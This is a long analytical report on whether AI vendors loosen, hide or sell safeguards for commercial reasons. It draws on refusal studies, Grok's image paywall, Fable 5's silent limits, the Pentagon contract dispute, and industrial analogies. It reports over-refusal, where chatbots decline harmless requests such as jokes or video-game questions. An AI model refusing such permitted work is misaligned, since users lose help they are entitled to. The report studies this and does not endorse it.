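A looks safer only because it is stricter. If the customer loosened A until it also blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, it might miss 30% of harmful ones, and B would be the better filter. A useful test therefore compares miss rates at the same false-positive rate, preferably at several settings. Setting both products to "medium" won't match their false-positive rates, since vendors define "medium" differently.

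Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) roughly compares two safeguards on real requests. Pasch used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. An automated classifier found 2,655 answers in which a model had refused on ethical grounds. When Pasch ran the prompts behind those answers through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that developers can use to screen text, it flagged only 30% of them.

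Either the models refused too much or the classifier missed harmful prompts. The unflagged prompts often involved things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games, so excessive refusal probably explains much of the disagreement. But the classifier doesn't cover every kind of harm, and nobody independently labeled the prompts as harmful or harmless, so the 30% can't be treated as the classifier's miss rate or the models' false-positive rate.

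### How users react to refusals

The same votes show how much people dislike being refused. Across 49,938 pairs of answers, ordinary answers won 36% of the time and otherwise lost or tied. Ethical refusals won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time. After accounting for factors including the models and the length of their answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points.

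Users were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. Longer refusals also did better. But people who choose to compare chatbots on a website may not be typical customers, and a vote doesn't record why someone preferred an answer.

In an experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 answers that ranged from flat refusal to full help. Each question came with either an innocent or a malicious reason for asking it, and every participant got some of both. Participants preferred full help even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. They were only imagining these motives, but the result suggests that satisfaction scores can reward a model for helping malicious users.

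Giving general information without usable details was the least unpopular way to withhold help, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. However, Zheng and colleagues designed these answers to seem cooperative without saying that anything was missing. A vendor that adopted this approach would please more users but make the safeguard harder to notice, and Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research drew complaints for the same reason.

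Models mostly refuse in a less popular way. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals.

This gives vendors a reason to refuse less, but it doesn't show that they have done so. The gain may also be small. Ethical refusals made up 2.66% of the answers in Pasch's data. If each one lowers the chance of winning by about 37 points, a typical model that stopped refusing altogether would raise its overall win rate by only about one point. It could get much of that gain by answering harmless requests it now refuses, without raising its miss rate.

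Vendors can also explain a refusal better instead of removing it. If they use AI judges to train or evaluate their models, the judges' greater tolerance for ethical refusals may reduce the pressure to remove such refusals.

Strict vendors can still do well in the market. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used similar voting data to model how people choose between AI systems. They found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but keep larger market shares because their answers are better. Proprietary models mainly lose users with risky prompts, who can turn to a weaker open-source model that refuses less. Managers can still feel pressure to reduce refusals. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't say no too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked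 ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

### Customers who don't pay, and settings that go wrong

The ChatGPT tests give some support to the claim that people who don't pay get less protection. In 2025, free users got worse answers to psychotic prompts and reached a small, easily tricked model much sooner. OpenAI did not sell the extra protection as a separate filter. Subscribers got it along with a better model and higher limits, so the most direct remedy would be to make the small model safer.

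Who has which plan matters less to people outside the conversation, such as the target of a scam or a weapon, because their risk depends largely on the least protected model an attacker can easily reach. A paid model that refuses more reliably does not protect the target if the attacker can use a less reliable one for free.

The tests provide much less evidence about how often customers choose a wrong setting, because none of them counted these mistakes. Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 suggests how much one wrong setting could matter. Failure-First's error shows how someone could miss the problem even while checking for it. A company that counts every empty response as a refusal could mistake a broken connection for a working filter.

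## How vendors have acted under commercial pressure

A test can show that a safeguard is weaker on one plan than on another, but not why the vendor made it weaker. Judging whether vendors loosen safeguards to win or keep business requires looking at their decisions, several of which became public in 2026.

### Grok's image paywall

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. In early January 2026, people were replying to photos of women and children on X, tagging Grok and asking it to undress them. Grok posted the results in public. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed 24 hours of images from the account and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, while the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

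By January 9, after an international outcry, users without a subscription were getting replies from Grok saying that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* put the subscription price at $8 a month. But CNN's *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* (Gold, 2026) reported that the limit covered only requests that tagged Grok in a post. Any X user could still press an "edit image" button on an uploaded picture, and Grok's website and app still made images for free.

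A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change insulting to victims and said it simply turned a feature for making unlawful images into "a premium service".

The argument for the paywall is that investigators could identify subscribers more easily from their card details. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert based in Britain, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos Grok users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. If that was typical, the paywall did little about the people causing much of the harm. A flat monthly fee of $8 is also a poor deterrent to heavy users, since someone who makes 800 images pays only a cent for each.

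On January 14, X announced a filter to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that this applied to everyone, including subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* described a narrower rule for generating new images, under which Grok would block images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing only where such images were illegal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* pointed out that the rules also differed depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab on X. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working.

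For about five days, xAI used a paywall in place of a filter, but its reasons are less clear. Gold reported that Musk had complained about the image tool's guardrails at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, that three senior safety staff had left, and that X's leaders boasted about record engagement during the scandal. xAI may plausibly have seen weak filters as good for business. But a company that just wanted to reduce the number of images quickly might also have put up a paywall, and nobody has shown how much money it brought in. The pressure for a real filter seems to have come from governments and the public, and that filter applied to paying customers too.

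### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its launch announcement listed safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these safeguards sent a request to a weaker model. The system card, a technical report that Anthropic publishes with each major model, also described a safeguard that the announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, reproduces the original passage about it.

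Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models, which includes building the systems that train them and designing the chips they run on. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without telling the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The affected share of those organizations' own traffic could be much higher. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would be weakening about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, it would be weakening about 3%.

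Anthropic said it limited Fable 5 because the model might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a contractual ban mostly restrains people who would have complied anyway. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's later statement explaining why it hid the limit. According to that statement, a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it until they find a way around it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner with very few false positives.

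Critics saw a conflict of interest because Anthropic was deciding that its competitors' work was dangerous and stood to gain if that work went badly. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position than the other safeguards did. He asked why, if AI research was so dangerous, Anthropic had not built a classifier for it as it had for biology. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him and several other critics, and reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

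The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about the motive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some of those reasons are competitive, and that its mistake was the secrecy. He seems right about what a company is entitled to do, but "safeguard" may still be the wrong word. A limit aimed only at careless developers could have exempted careful ones, much as Anthropic exempts vetted security testers from its cyber blocks. The original passage mentions no such exemption. Anthropic itself calls the measure "competitive use safeguards" in a later part of its *System Card* (2026).

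Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days and switched to the same visible fallback it uses for cyber and biology requests. It kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives. One reader who commented on the *Silent safeguards* essay had already triggered the new classifier while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The visible fallback let that reader see what had happened. Under the original design, Anthropic would have heard few complaints about wrongly weakened answers, because users wouldn't have known they were getting them.

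This case is weak evidence that commercial pressure loosens safeguards, since Anthropic added a restriction and kept it. It is much better evidence that a vendor can call a measure a safety measure when it protects the vendor's business. Customers learned of the restriction only because Anthropic disclosed it, on one page of a 319-page document. Their reaction then forced an improvement. AI safety researchers who could not tell whether their work would trigger the limits had become reluctant to use the model at all, and a vendor has good commercial reasons to keep such customers.

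### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a deal worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These contractual limits forbid certain uses but, unlike a classifier, don't block requests.

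On January 9, 2026, a Defense Department memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A lawful use can still cross Anthropic's limits. US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons.

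Talks broke down in February. According to AEI, Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum to accept the department's terms or face a canceled contract, compelled cooperation or designation as a supply chain risk. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Built In reported that Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

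### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal on February 28. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI gave up less on technical controls. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its filters and other safeguards, updates its own classifiers, and involves staff with security clearances in the work.

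OpenAI argues that its Pentagon deal protects the same red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal doesn't provide. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government could not widen the permitted uses by changing them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurance about mass domestic surveillance misleading at best. On March 2, OpenAI published additional language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The published limits became clearer after the deal, which suggests that the buyer could not dictate everything.

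Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google's April deal allows any lawful government purpose and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. OpenAI had not made this last concession. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. More than 600 employees signed a letter of protest. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

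However, Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review.

On May 1, the department announced agreements covering eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Warren complained two months later that the department had given Congress and the public almost no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not. She also cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in.

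### Where the dispute stands

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

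Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

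Neither side had backed down by November 20, when Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. He also said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". But the department had found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

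This is the closest thing to a test of whether a large buyer can get a vendor to change its safeguards by taking its money elsewhere, and Anthropic did not change them. But the $200 million contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, about a quarter of one percent of the $81.3 billion it raised when it went public in November. A vendor that depended on the military for half its revenue might have behaved differently.

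The designation was a much bigger threat than the loss of the contract. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed that estimate. An ordinary customer, however large, can take its business elsewhere but can't stop a vendor's other customers from using the product in their government work. The dispute therefore shows more about government power than about buyer power.

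The appeals court's reasoning could matter more for safeguards than the money. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude, which it had trained and could in theory update. The court also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those refusals. OpenAI also trains its own models, and it cites its power to update classifiers as a protection. If the ruling stands, a vendor that wants government work has a reason to hand over control of its safeguards before being asked.

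### Following rivals or following a customer

The department's January memo demanded the same wording from every company in its military deals. xAI reached an agreement to put Grok on classified systems in February, OpenAI followed within days, and Google signed in April. These deals can look like a race to the bottom, but companies facing the same buyer can end up with similar terms even if none of them copies another.

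Competition still weakened Anthropic's position, since the department had other suppliers. OpenAI got the business, but it said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Those positions make it hard to describe the episode as simply rivals undercutting each other.

AI companies' own rules provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* normally forbids releasing a model with a dangerous capability that OpenAI rates "High" until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception for cases where another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

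OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may not last.

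The reason for the exception is that withholding a dangerous ability does less good once it is available elsewhere. This makes sense for one company, but less so when several follow the same reasoning. Suppose a careless developer's release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 3%, and each lab that then relaxes its own safeguards adds another 0.2 percentage points. Each lab's contribution is small, but five labs would raise the chance to 4%, together adding half as much risk as the careless developer did.

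The condition about staying more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful competitor. The promise of a public acknowledgment is more useful because, if OpenAI keeps it, outsiders will be able to tell a response to a rival from an ordinary policy change, which is otherwise very difficult. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, and doesn't establish that OpenAI has ever done so.

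The temporary exemption from Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 shows why it is hard to tell whether a vendor is imitating rivals or responding to customer pressure. Customers had objected to the rule, and the exemption did not require a rival to loosen its own rules first. But customers' objections carry more weight when they could buy a similar model elsewhere, so competition may have played a part even without imitation.

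### Vendors that gave something up

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model safer. This reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point improvement.

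That is a real sacrifice in a market where buyers compare models by test scores, but the new model is still far more capable of hacking than the old one. The method also suits Moonshot, which released the model's weights to the public in November. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, where Moonshot has no classifiers or abuse monitoring, so it had to act almost entirely during training. The sacrifice doesn't appear to have hurt the model's standing. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

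Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is more relevant to the sale of safeguards than the delay is, because Anthropic is holding back a product it could sell.

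Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. The delay addresses a small part of Howard's complaint that Anthropic restricted everyone's frontier research except its own.

Both companies made these choices without waiting for their competitors to do the same, so competition does not force every vendor to the lowest standard. The choices may also have helped the companies commercially, since a reputation for caution may win customers who value it. Such choices can have little effect, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), modeled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is much shorter than the company's six-week delay partly because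 its competitors keep going, as in Gan's model of three labs.

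## Evidence from older industries that sold safety as an option

Most of the AI companies' decisions described so far are too recent for anyone to have traced their full effects. In older industries, investigators and researchers have pieced together much of what happened when software companies charged extra for security features, Boeing delivered a standard warning that worked only with a paid option, and factories in India hired their own pollution auditors.

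### The email logs that came with a premium licence

In May and June 2023, hackers whom US investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations that used Microsoft's cloud. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major cyberattacks for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in.

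The State Department discovered the theft, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department was able to do so because it had bought a premium licence, G5, that included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its security staff had written their own alert to flag unusual access in that log. The alert went off on June 16, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day.

Few other victims, if any, had the log. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) re-created much of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. CISA advised other agencies to look for those traces, but only agencies with a G5 licence could do so.

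The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it was also a victim. Microsoft then turned on the premium logs for Commerce, but they covered only activity from that point on. Nobody could recover the earlier records, because Microsoft had not collected them for customers without the licence. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had got in on June 21, but audit logs it supplied later put the date at June 6. The British victims also lacked the logs, and investigators there could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

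AI vendors that keep no prompts create the same kind of gap. A vendor can add a stricter filter after it discovers misuse, but it can't recover requests it never stored. A customer with zero data retention may be unable to find out what a thief did with its account before anyone noticed the theft.

Having the log was not enough. According to the Board, few organizations analyzed it in detail, and smaller ones would struggle to do so. State's staff drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and their alert had raised false alarms before. Giving every victim the log could have let more of them investigate the theft properly, but perhaps only a few would have caught it themselves.

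The way Microsoft sold its logs made the break-in harder to detect and investigate, but did not cause it. The Board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft", which included leaving a key from 2016 in service after its planned retirement in 2021.

The State Department's purchase also protected organizations that had not paid. After the department warned Microsoft, the company identified the other 21 victims and shut the hackers out. Because of this benefit to others, too few customers may buy a log even when they bear the direct losses themselves.

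The agencies without the log did bear many of those losses, because the hackers read the agencies' email. In Tsoy's model, customers with a lot to lose make up for safety that the provider leaves out, but the Commerce Department had a lot to lose and still lacked the log. One department is weak evidence, and it may not have known how useful the log would be. But customers have even less reason to buy an AI filter when it would mainly protect strangers.

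The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging for security logs. In March 2024, it wrote that Microsoft had sold detailed logging as part of a paid package "until recently". The Board also wanted a minimum standard requiring all cloud companies to log any access to a customer's business data, including their own access, let the customer read the logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months.

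The Board accepted that many customers would still need extra tools to analyze their logs. AI vendors could likewise give every customer a record of which safeguards screened each request and charge only for tools that analyze those records.

### The surcharge for single sign-on

Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees use one login for many applications. It reduces the number of passwords they reuse or write down, and it lets the employer revoke a departing employee's access from one place. Many software companies include it only in their premium plans, and some customers call the extra cost the "SSO tax".

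CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) examined why smaller companies rarely use single sign-on. The premium plans that include it cost more per user and typically require a minimum number of users. For example, a company with eight employees would pay $80 a month for a basic plan at $10 per user. If the plan with single sign-on cost $20 per user and had a 25-user minimum, the company would pay $500 a month, more than six times as much, even though the price per user only doubled.

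Vendors told CISA that single sign-on was worth its price and that tiers suited different budgets. CISA described bundling as a recognized way to get as much as possible out of customers, which is close to Mussa and Rosen's explanation of why sellers reduce the quality of cheap versions. In earlier guidance, CISA and the National Security Agency had called single sign-on "a table stakes feature for organizations of all sizes". The 2024 study recommended that vendors separate it from premium bundles and relax their minimums.

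But price was only one obstacle. Customers complained that setup instructions were incomplete, vague and often wrong. Some had old software that didn't support single sign-on, and many had nobody with the time or skill to install it. Customers also tended to prioritize single sign-on only after a security incident. Removing the surcharge might therefore raise adoption less than its critics expect. The study relied on focus groups and published research, so it can't show how many break-ins the surcharge led to. In announcing the study, CISA (2024) said only that vendors' business practices "may inadvertently reduce the security posture of their customers".

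AI vendors bundle safeguards in a similar way. For example, only Anthropic's Enterprise customers can limit Defense Access to one team. AI customers probably have similar setup problems, because the documentation for AI filters can be confusing.

However, employees can tell whether single sign-on works when they log in, while the buyer of an AI filter can't easily tell whether it is running. A break-in also hurts the company that went without single sign-on, as well as the people whose data it holds, so the company has some reason to pay for it, but a company whose chatbot helps a scammer may lose nothing.

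### Boeing's warning that needed a paid option

The Boeing 737 MAX has sensors on both sides of the cockpit that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack (AOA). Boeing intended every MAX to have an AOA Disagree alert, designed to light up when the two sides' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It also sold an optional dial that showed pilots the angle itself. Among MAX aircraft delivered before October 2018, the alert worked only on those with the dial, which were fewer than one in five.

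The House Transportation Committee majority staff's 2020 *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* traces how this happened. In January 2014, Boeing's requirements linked the alert to the dial. That November, Boeing told its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, that the two should be separate, and the next versions of the software separated them. Boeing then reported a different bug, in which the alert could appear when a sensor's data was invalid. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by making the software check for the dial before showing the alert, which linked the two again. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this side effect.

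In a May 2019 statement that ASDNews (2019) reposted, Boeing pointed to the software "delivered to Boeing" but did not mention that it had approved that software.

The evidence therefore points to a software error, not a decision to charge for the alert. The paid option still mattered, because if every aircraft had come with the dial, the same fix would have left every alert working.

Boeing discovered the missing alert in August 2017, judged that its absence did not make the aircraft less safe, and postponed the repair until a software update planned for 2020. One employee argued that pilots should know "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By November 2018, about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft in service lacked a working alert.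 According to Claims Journal (2019), Southwest Airlines said Boeing told it about the problem only after a Lion Air MAX had crashed.

That crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, bringing the total to 346. Neither airline had bought the dial. Early findings in both investigations indicated that false sensor readings had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

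The missing alert did not trigger MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee, Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. A working alert could also have warned the crew of the aircraft's previous flight, and then its mechanics, about the faulty sensor. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. On this evidence, the missing alert did not cause either crash, but a working one might have prevented the Lion Air crash.

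After the Lion Air crash, Boeing brought the repair forward, and the FAA approved it in February 2019. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) promised a working alert on every new MAX and a way for owners of existing aircraft to activate the alert. The dial remained optional. The FAA's acting head explained that safety rules had not required the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design.

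Boeing's *737 MAX Software Update* says the company "doesn't put a price on required safety features", but this assurance doesn't cover features that are useful for safety without being required.

The most useful lesson for AI vendors is to include their cheapest plan when they test each safeguard. Airlines and pilots relied on the manual and believed the alert was on, and Boeing itself didn't discover the problem for two years. An AI vendor could just as easily link a standard filter to a paid option by mistake and never notice if its staff test only accounts with every option turned on.

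Each aircraft has an approved design, so the FAA could say exactly what was missing. Most AI filters have no equivalent. Unlike aircraft repairs, a software fix on an AI vendor's own servers can reach all customers at once, but one bad update can also remove a safeguard from all of them.

Passengers and crew were most at risk on the MAX, and they had no say in which options the airline bought. But airlines also had a lot to lose in a crash, which gave them a strong reason to buy safety equipment.

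### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Unlike these histories, a randomized experiment can show what would have happened under a different payment arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports one conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing its certification if it filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

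The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

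The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. For particles from boiler chimneys, they counted how many readings fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Independent readings just under the limit |
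| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant hires its own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

The difference probably didn't arise because more honest auditors preferred the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they worked under the new one.

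Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they thought those readings were genuine.

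The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work, all at once, so it can't establish how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not test them separately. A reform that only moved the auditor's fee to a central fund might achieve much less.

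Even so, this is the strongest causal evidence here that how auditors are paid affects how honestly they report. An audit firm that an AI vendor chooses and pays would face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. A vendor that measures its own miss rate has an even more direct interest in the result. Pollution hurts people who live near a plant, while the plant gains from a false report, so Gujarat is a closer parallel to AI-assisted scams than the theft of Microsoft customers' email is.

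Gujarat required the audits, so the experiment can't show whether customers go without an optional AI filter when they have to pay for it. Pollution is also easier to check than a filter's performance. The colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the results with a legal limit. There is generally no legal limit on an AI filter's miss rate, and the measured rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries.

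Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had ordered utilities cut off at about one in ten of the plants. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those plants cleaned up most. An honest report that an AI filter is weak would probably change much less if nobody could penalize the vendor.

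## How a buyer can test whether a safeguard is in force

A company that buys an AI filter can check much about it on its own, even without a legal limit like Gujarat's to measure against. Most of the cost is staff time, because the API charges are small.

### Turning a promise into something measurable

Suppose a software company runs a help chatbot on Claude Fable 5 and wants to know whether Anthropic's cyber classifiers protect it. "Our chatbot has cyber safeguards" is too vague to test. The company could write this instead:

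"When our live chatbot sends a request to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, a cyber classifier screens it. At most 2% of requests for working attack code get an answer that would help an attacker."

This version names the safeguard, the model, the account and the route, and sets a miss rate. The company may have to choose that rate itself, since Anthropic didn't give one even when it announced its retrained biology classifier. It should also set a limit on false positives, because a filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

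The company also has to decide what counts as a miss. If the classifier blocks a request and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers it, the classifier has worked, but the user may still get attack code. The company should record how often the classifier blocked a request and how often the final answer was harmful.

Next, the company should export its configuration and keep a dated copy that includes the model version, filter thresholds, project and region. It should also check its code for individual requests that override the application's filter settings, which Azure allows.

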